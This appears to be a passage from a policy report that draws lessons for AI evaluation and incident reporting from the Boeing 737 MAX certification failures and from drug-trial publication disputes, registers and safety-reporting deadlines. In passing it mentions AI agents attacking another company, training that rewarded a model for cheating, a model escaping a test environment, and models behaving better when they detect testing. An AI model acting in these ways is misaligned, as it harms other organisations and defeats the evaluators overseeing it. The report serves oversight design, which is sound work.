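| Flies too low on purpose and reports it the next day | The same, because the violation was deliberate |
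| Makes a mistake that causes an accident, and reports it | The pilot gets no immunity, and NASA passes the report to the NTSB and the FAA with the pilot's name on it |

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incident reports, inspired partly by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as confirmed harm, which could reveal near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

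AI researchers would need a different kind of immunity, however, because they don't hold licences that a regulator could promise not to suspend. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An AI hub would therefore have to protect people from their employers, which is harder than getting a regulator to waive a penalty. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular fault in an unreleased model, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same kind of airliner.

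### How Boeing helped certify the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety standards. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

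The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down again and again, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

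Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the aircraft's horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not know.

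The House of Representatives' transport committee, which published its report in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld other information:

- In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.
- A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it either.
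- In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of such employees who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expanded role of MCAS. The group therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

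The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing had scattered the relevant information across many documents. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. Both views are compatible with the narrower lesson that delegation works only if the manufacturer tells the regulator about important changes, which Boeing had commercial reasons not to do.

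### What the 2020 reform changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA whether or not it asks. This includes the intended function and possible failures of any system, such as MCAS, that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have told the FAA.

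A similar duty to disclose certain kinds of facts without being asked would help AI evaluators more than a longer questionnaire. METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 could cover only the problems METR thought to ask about. A law or contract could require a developer to disclose facts such as any training that rewarded a model for cheating, or any change to the model after the evaluator tested it.

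Under the law, supervisors of employees who act for the FAA may not harass or threaten them to influence their decisions, or give them other duties that conflict with this work. The FAA must approve each new appointee and assign its own staff to advise appointees. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. The law also extends whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers.

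These changes have reduced the pressure, but not eliminated it. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decided whom to lay off. METR's staff at Anthropic are less exposed to such retaliation, because another organisation employs them.

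### An investigation board for AI

People proposed an NTSB for AI well before the summer of 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents and make safety recommendations. The Hugging Face attack made the idea more popular. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the attack. In September, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

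Existing laws would not have produced such an investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. An individual legislator cannot force a company to hand over evidence either. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI for logs that an NTSB investigator could have subpoenaed, and a letter from his office complained that the company had not released them.

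Some reformers would start with a smaller step than creating a new agency. StateScoop reports that the Aspen Policy Academy has suggested that companies in Utah's "sandbox", a state programme for trying out AI products, should pledge to publish the findings of incident investigations. A pledge is quicker to arrange, but a company with something to hide may not sign.

Reformers also disagree about whether investigators should be able to order changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a single agency that has access to all the information it needs and can make developers improve their security, much as America's nuclear regulator can. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours aviation's separation of companies, regulators and investigators, and argues that without it, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise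 them. Aviation gives some support to both. The NTSB can't make the FAA accept its recommendations, but if the FAA had investigated the MAX crashes alone, it would have been judging its own approval of the aircraft.

Separation seems better for AI, but the NTSB sends much of its advice to a regulator that can turn it into binding rules, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. An AI board would have to send its recommendations straight to developers. Congress could at least require developers to reply publicly within 90 days.

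Other parts of aviation's system would be much harder to copy:

| | Aircraft accident | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A crash is hard to hide | The developer may not notice, or may be the only one who knows |
| Physical evidence | Wreckage that investigators can lock away | Usually none, only files that someone can alter or erase |
| Recordings | Crash-resistant recorders, with contents set by law | Whatever the developer chose to log |
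| Engineering baseline | An approved design and detailed safety standards | No agreed specification of how the model should behave |
| Repeating the event | Simulators and tests of surviving parts | The same model, run again thousands of times |

Discovery is the most urgent problem, because a board can't investigate an incident it never hears about. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This slightly overstates the problem, since Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. But victims can't discover every incident, particularly if a model misbehaves only inside its developer's systems. An AI board would need legally required reports, confidential tips and evaluators with access to logs.

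Public databases of AI incidents are less useful than their counterparts in aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI databases cover many industries and lack aviation's system for investigating incidents. Much of their information comes from the press, so they mostly record incidents that others have already found.

Investigators of AI incidents would lack an engineering baseline, which would limit what they could conclude. If a bolt is missing from an aircraft, aviation investigators can compare the aircraft with its approved design, identify the fault and tell every airline to check for it. An AI model has no such design for its behaviour, so investigators might find that an agent attacked another company and still be unable to say which part of its training was responsible, or how to check other models for the same fault. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns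 that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards.

AI investigators would have a big advantage over air crash investigators because they could put the same model back in the same situation many times, changing one detail at a time. But this works only if the developer keeps the model and lets investigators run it. An AI board would therefore need the power to preserve a model that its developer had sealed away, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and to run it once there was a secure place to do so.

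An AI board would also need a shorter timetable than aviation's. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report that takes 17 months can still save lives, but AI developers replace their models every few months. An AI board should therefore put more effort into the 30-day report than the NTSB does, and publish it even if the causes are still uncertain.

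## Drug trials and drug regulation

A drug company normally pays for the trials of its own products and writes the contract with the researchers. In the 1990s, these contracts commonly let the company decide whether to publish the results. After two public disputes, medicine adopted public trial registers, deadlines for reporting results and stricter rules on contracts. But sponsors often miss the deadlines, and regulators rarely punish them.

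### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987, Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the maker's claim that other versions were not equivalent. By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four products were equivalent. Her team calculated that switching patients to the other products might save $356 million a year.

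*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) reports that Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. Company representatives had inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems, but now they listed scores of supposed faults and complained to the university's leaders. Two university inquiries found only minor, easily corrected problems.

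The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but she withdrew it twelve days before. Under her contract, the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Boots, and the university would not defend her if the company sued. University policy already banned such clauses, but nobody in the administration had reviewed Dong's contract. The policy allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 if it wanted to file a patent.

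That July, company employees published Dong's data without crediting her team, in a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA finally published her paper in 1997, after the Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company was misbranding Synthroid.

University lawyers had earlier reassured Dong that clauses like hers had never prevented publication. This should worry AI evaluators who work under a veto that no developer has used, because that record is weak evidence of what a company will do when a finding threatens its main product.

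### Nancy Olivieri and the duty to warn

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, led trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. The Canadian company Apotex helped pay for the trials. In 1996, she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to revise the information she gave patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she told patients about the risk. One contract barred her from disclosing results for a year after the trial ended unless Apotex consented.

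Olivieri warned the patients anyway, and later reported signs that the drug might also damage the liver. Other scientists disputed this, and regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved deferiprone for patients the standard treatment did not suit. An inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded in 2001 that she had been right to warn patients, and that the hospital and university had not supported her effectively.

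Olivieri had reason to warn people even if she was wrong about the drug, because her patients needed to know about a credible risk while they could still decide whether to keep taking the drug. An AI evaluator who sees signs of an attack in a developer's logs may be in a similar position.

After what was evidently the Olivieri case, the University of Toronto and its hospitals banned contract clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results", according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. But better contracts don't remove all the pressure on researchers. *Caveat Medicus*, an interview study of clinicians who had published reports of serious reactions to cancer drugs, found that six had received support from other academics, four hostility, and two a neutral response. One head of department told a job applicant, "you will not make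 friends with this kind of research".

### What universities let sponsors do

In 2005, Michelle Mello of Harvard and two colleagues published a survey of research administrators at American medical schools. They wrote to 122 schools and 107 replied, according to *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005). More than 85% of the administrators said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. They disagreed much more about subtler kinds of control:

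| Contract term | Would allow | Would refuse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor drafts the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers may not share data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* points out that Mello's team could not examine the actual contracts. This limitation is important because Dong's university would also have said that it refused vetoes.

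In a 2016 study, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 gave the company a right to review the paper or to block it. Most papers from these trials did not mention the agreement. METR, by contrast, has usually told readers what rights a developer had over its text.

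Researchers could also lack the data they needed. A 2002 survey by Duke Health found that, at the median institution, only 1% of agreements for multi-site studies guaranteed authors access to all the data. Most researchers could see the data from their own site, but they could not use it to check whether the sponsor had summarised the other sites' data fairly. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with their first sample of transcripts.

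### What selective publication hides

The FDA has a much fuller set of trial results than the journals do, because companies must submit their trials when they apply to sell a drug. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used the agency's reviews to find out what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients:

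| FDA's view of the trial | Published with that result | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. Only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, were positive. The published papers also overstated the drugs' effect by about a third overall, though the drugs still beat a placebo when Turner's team combined all the trials.

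Trial reporting has since improved, though not enough. In an update covering newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that all 15 positive trials had been published with conclusions that matched the FDA's, but only 7 of 15 negative trials had.

Nobody can do the same calculation for AI evaluations, because nobody has a complete list of them. The European AI Office may come closest, since it receives developers' unredacted reports on their models, but a developer could leave out an evaluation that it abandoned halfway.

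### Registers and deadlines

A public register records a trial before anyone knows its results. Psychiatric News (2005) reported that by August 2005, medical journals and drug companies had agreed that sponsors would register all drug trials beyond the earliest phase before starting them. The aim was to stop sponsors from changing their planned analysis once a trial was over. The journals could enforce the agreement by refusing papers on unregistered trials.

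American law now requires sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest phase to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and generally to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the main data. In Europe, the deadline for the results summary is 12 months after the end of a trial in adults and six months for a trial in children, according to a letter from Health Action International (2026) and other health groups. Sponsors there must also post a summary for laypeople.

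Most research universities in the United States and Canada now have written policies that allow only a short delay in publishing a paper, usually less than six months, so that the sponsor can remove its confidential information and apply for patents.

### How well sponsors comply

The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. On 30 March, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) noted that the FDA did not disclose which years the figure covered. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether compliance is improving.

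The European figures are worse. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials due to report on the EU's new register. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials, late for 20, and nothing of substance for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 posted documents that lacked data on a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. Bruckner concluded that regulators never checked what the files contained.

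The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who follow the agency, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, 2026). Both explanations are probably true of some sponsors. But carelessness alone can't explain Turner's results, because careless companies would have lost track of their positive trials too.

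Enforcement has been very light. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices listed no fines as of July. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

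The FDA (2024) explained to campaigners who wanted more fines why it is cautious about imposing them. Before it can fine a sponsor, it has to prove the violation and offer a hearing. The sponsor can then appeal, eventually to a federal court. The agency also has to read non-public documents to decide whether the law covers a particular trial. An AI law with complicated exemptions would create similar work for its regulator.

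European regulators have also preferred reminders. In EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), they promised better monitoring and said their quarterly reports would show how many trials had posted results by the end of 2026. National regulators can impose penalties, but Bruckner was still asking when the first of them would fine a company.

### Inspecting the original records

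Drug regulators can read a company's raw records as well as its summaries. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) to Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss and diabetes drug semaglutide, shows why access to the raw records matters. Companies must report serious, unexpected problems with drugs already on sale within 15 days. Novo Nordisk's staff and contractors had thrown out some reports because they supposedly did not identify a patient. FDA inspectors found the identifying details in the original documents, including those of a man who had died after taking semaglutide.

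Novo Nordisk had also rejected a report from a person disabled by a stroke because that person did not think the drug was responsible. The rule requires a report whether or not anyone blames the drug. The company had found some of these problems itself but closed its internal case without fully fixing them.

An inspector who saw only the company's list of valid reports would have missed all this. AI evaluators should likewise ask for the incidents that a developer's staff looked at and dismissed. But the FDA was slow to act, sending its warning letter 13 months after the inspection ended.

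### Seven days or fifteen

Drug companies have short deadlines for reporting dangers that emerge during a trial. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the relevant page of the US federal regulations, sets two main ones:

| Finding | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected reaction that killed a patient or put one at immediate risk of death, and that the drug may have caused | 7 days after the company first receives the information | The FDA |
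| Any other serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or other evidence of a significant risk to people | 15 days after the company decides that the finding qualifies | The FDA and every researcher to whom the company supplies the drug for trials |

The seven-day deadline starts when the company receives the news, but the 15-day deadline starts only when the company decides that a finding qualifies, so a company can delay it by deciding slowly. The 15-day rule also covers animal experiments and other people's studies. Filing a report is not an admission that the company's drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

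Urgent warnings can go out before public reports. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of the hormone drug tibolone that ended early because the drug increased the risk that breast cancer would return. According to a German television programme, the manufacturer informed regulators, ethics committees, study centres and participants, but the results did not appear in print for another year and a half, so doctors outside the trial had to wait for the evidence.

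### Committees that can see the results early

In many trials, patients, doctors and the company do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This prevents bias, but it can hide harm. Suppose a trial gives the drug to 1,000 older patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 42 of the 2,000 have heart attacks. The company sees only the total, which may look normal for their age. If 30 of the 42 were taking the drug, there is a serious problem, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

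A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who can see such a split while the trial is running. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance document, says the sponsor sets up the committee but the committee should be independent of the sponsor. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and should disclose only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. It normally accepts weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop one for success. Because repeated checks will sometimes raise false alarms, members should agree on their methods before they see any results.

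Despite their access, these committees have limited formal power because the sponsor makes the final decision. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious harm.

METR's team at Anthropic is in a somewhat similar position, with private evidence but no power to stop anything. A written charter would make its advice harder to ignore. Before a training run, the developer and the evaluator could agree on which measurements to check, how often, and what result would lead the evaluator to recommend a pause. This would have helped with Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

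### What AI evaluation can borrow

AI evaluators could start a register without a new law. Before getting access, an evaluator would file the developer's name, the questions it would study, the start date and the date its report was due. It could use a codename for an unreleased model and keep its detailed test plan under seal until the report came out. If no report appeared, anyone who checked the register would know that one was missing. With such a register, METR's pilot could not have let companies withdraw without the public knowing. AI evaluators can publish without a journal, so journals could not enforce registration, but the main evaluators could agree to refuse unregistered work.

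A capped review period would also be easy to adopt. Dong's sponsor held up her paper for years, while her university's policy would have allowed 90 days at most. AI models change so quickly that ten business days might be a better limit. The contract would have to say that the evaluator may publish when time runs out, because otherwise a developer could block a report by never replying. A cap would not limit what the developer could redact, so redactions would still need separate rules.

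The seven-day deadline is too long for AI agents that can attack another company in four days, but other parts of the drug rules would work well for AI. The time limit should start when the developer or evaluator first learns of a danger, and the worst dangers should have the shortest limit. A developer should also have to alert all its evaluators when one of them finds something serious. If a model escaped from one evaluator's test environment, for example, the others could check their own environments before running it again.

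Other parts of the drug system depend on the product staying the same. A tablet sold next year will contain the same chemical as the one in the trial, so results that arrive a year late are still useful. In that time, an AI developer may replace its model or change the model's tools and safeguards, so evaluators would need to report within weeks and say which changes would make their results out of date. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better.

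The biggest difference is that a company can't sell a new drug without approval, which gives it a strong reason to show the regulator its failed trials along with its successes. The regulator loses some of this leverage once the drug is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies companies had to do after approval were behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study*, a report on research published in July 2026, is more encouraging. It says companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that needed them, and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true if companies often finish late.

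AI developers in the United States can launch a model without anyone's approval, so a register of AI evaluations would have to rely on the same weaker kind of pressure as drug registers. It would need someone to check the entries and publish a list of overdue reports, and a regulator willing to fine developers whose reports are late.
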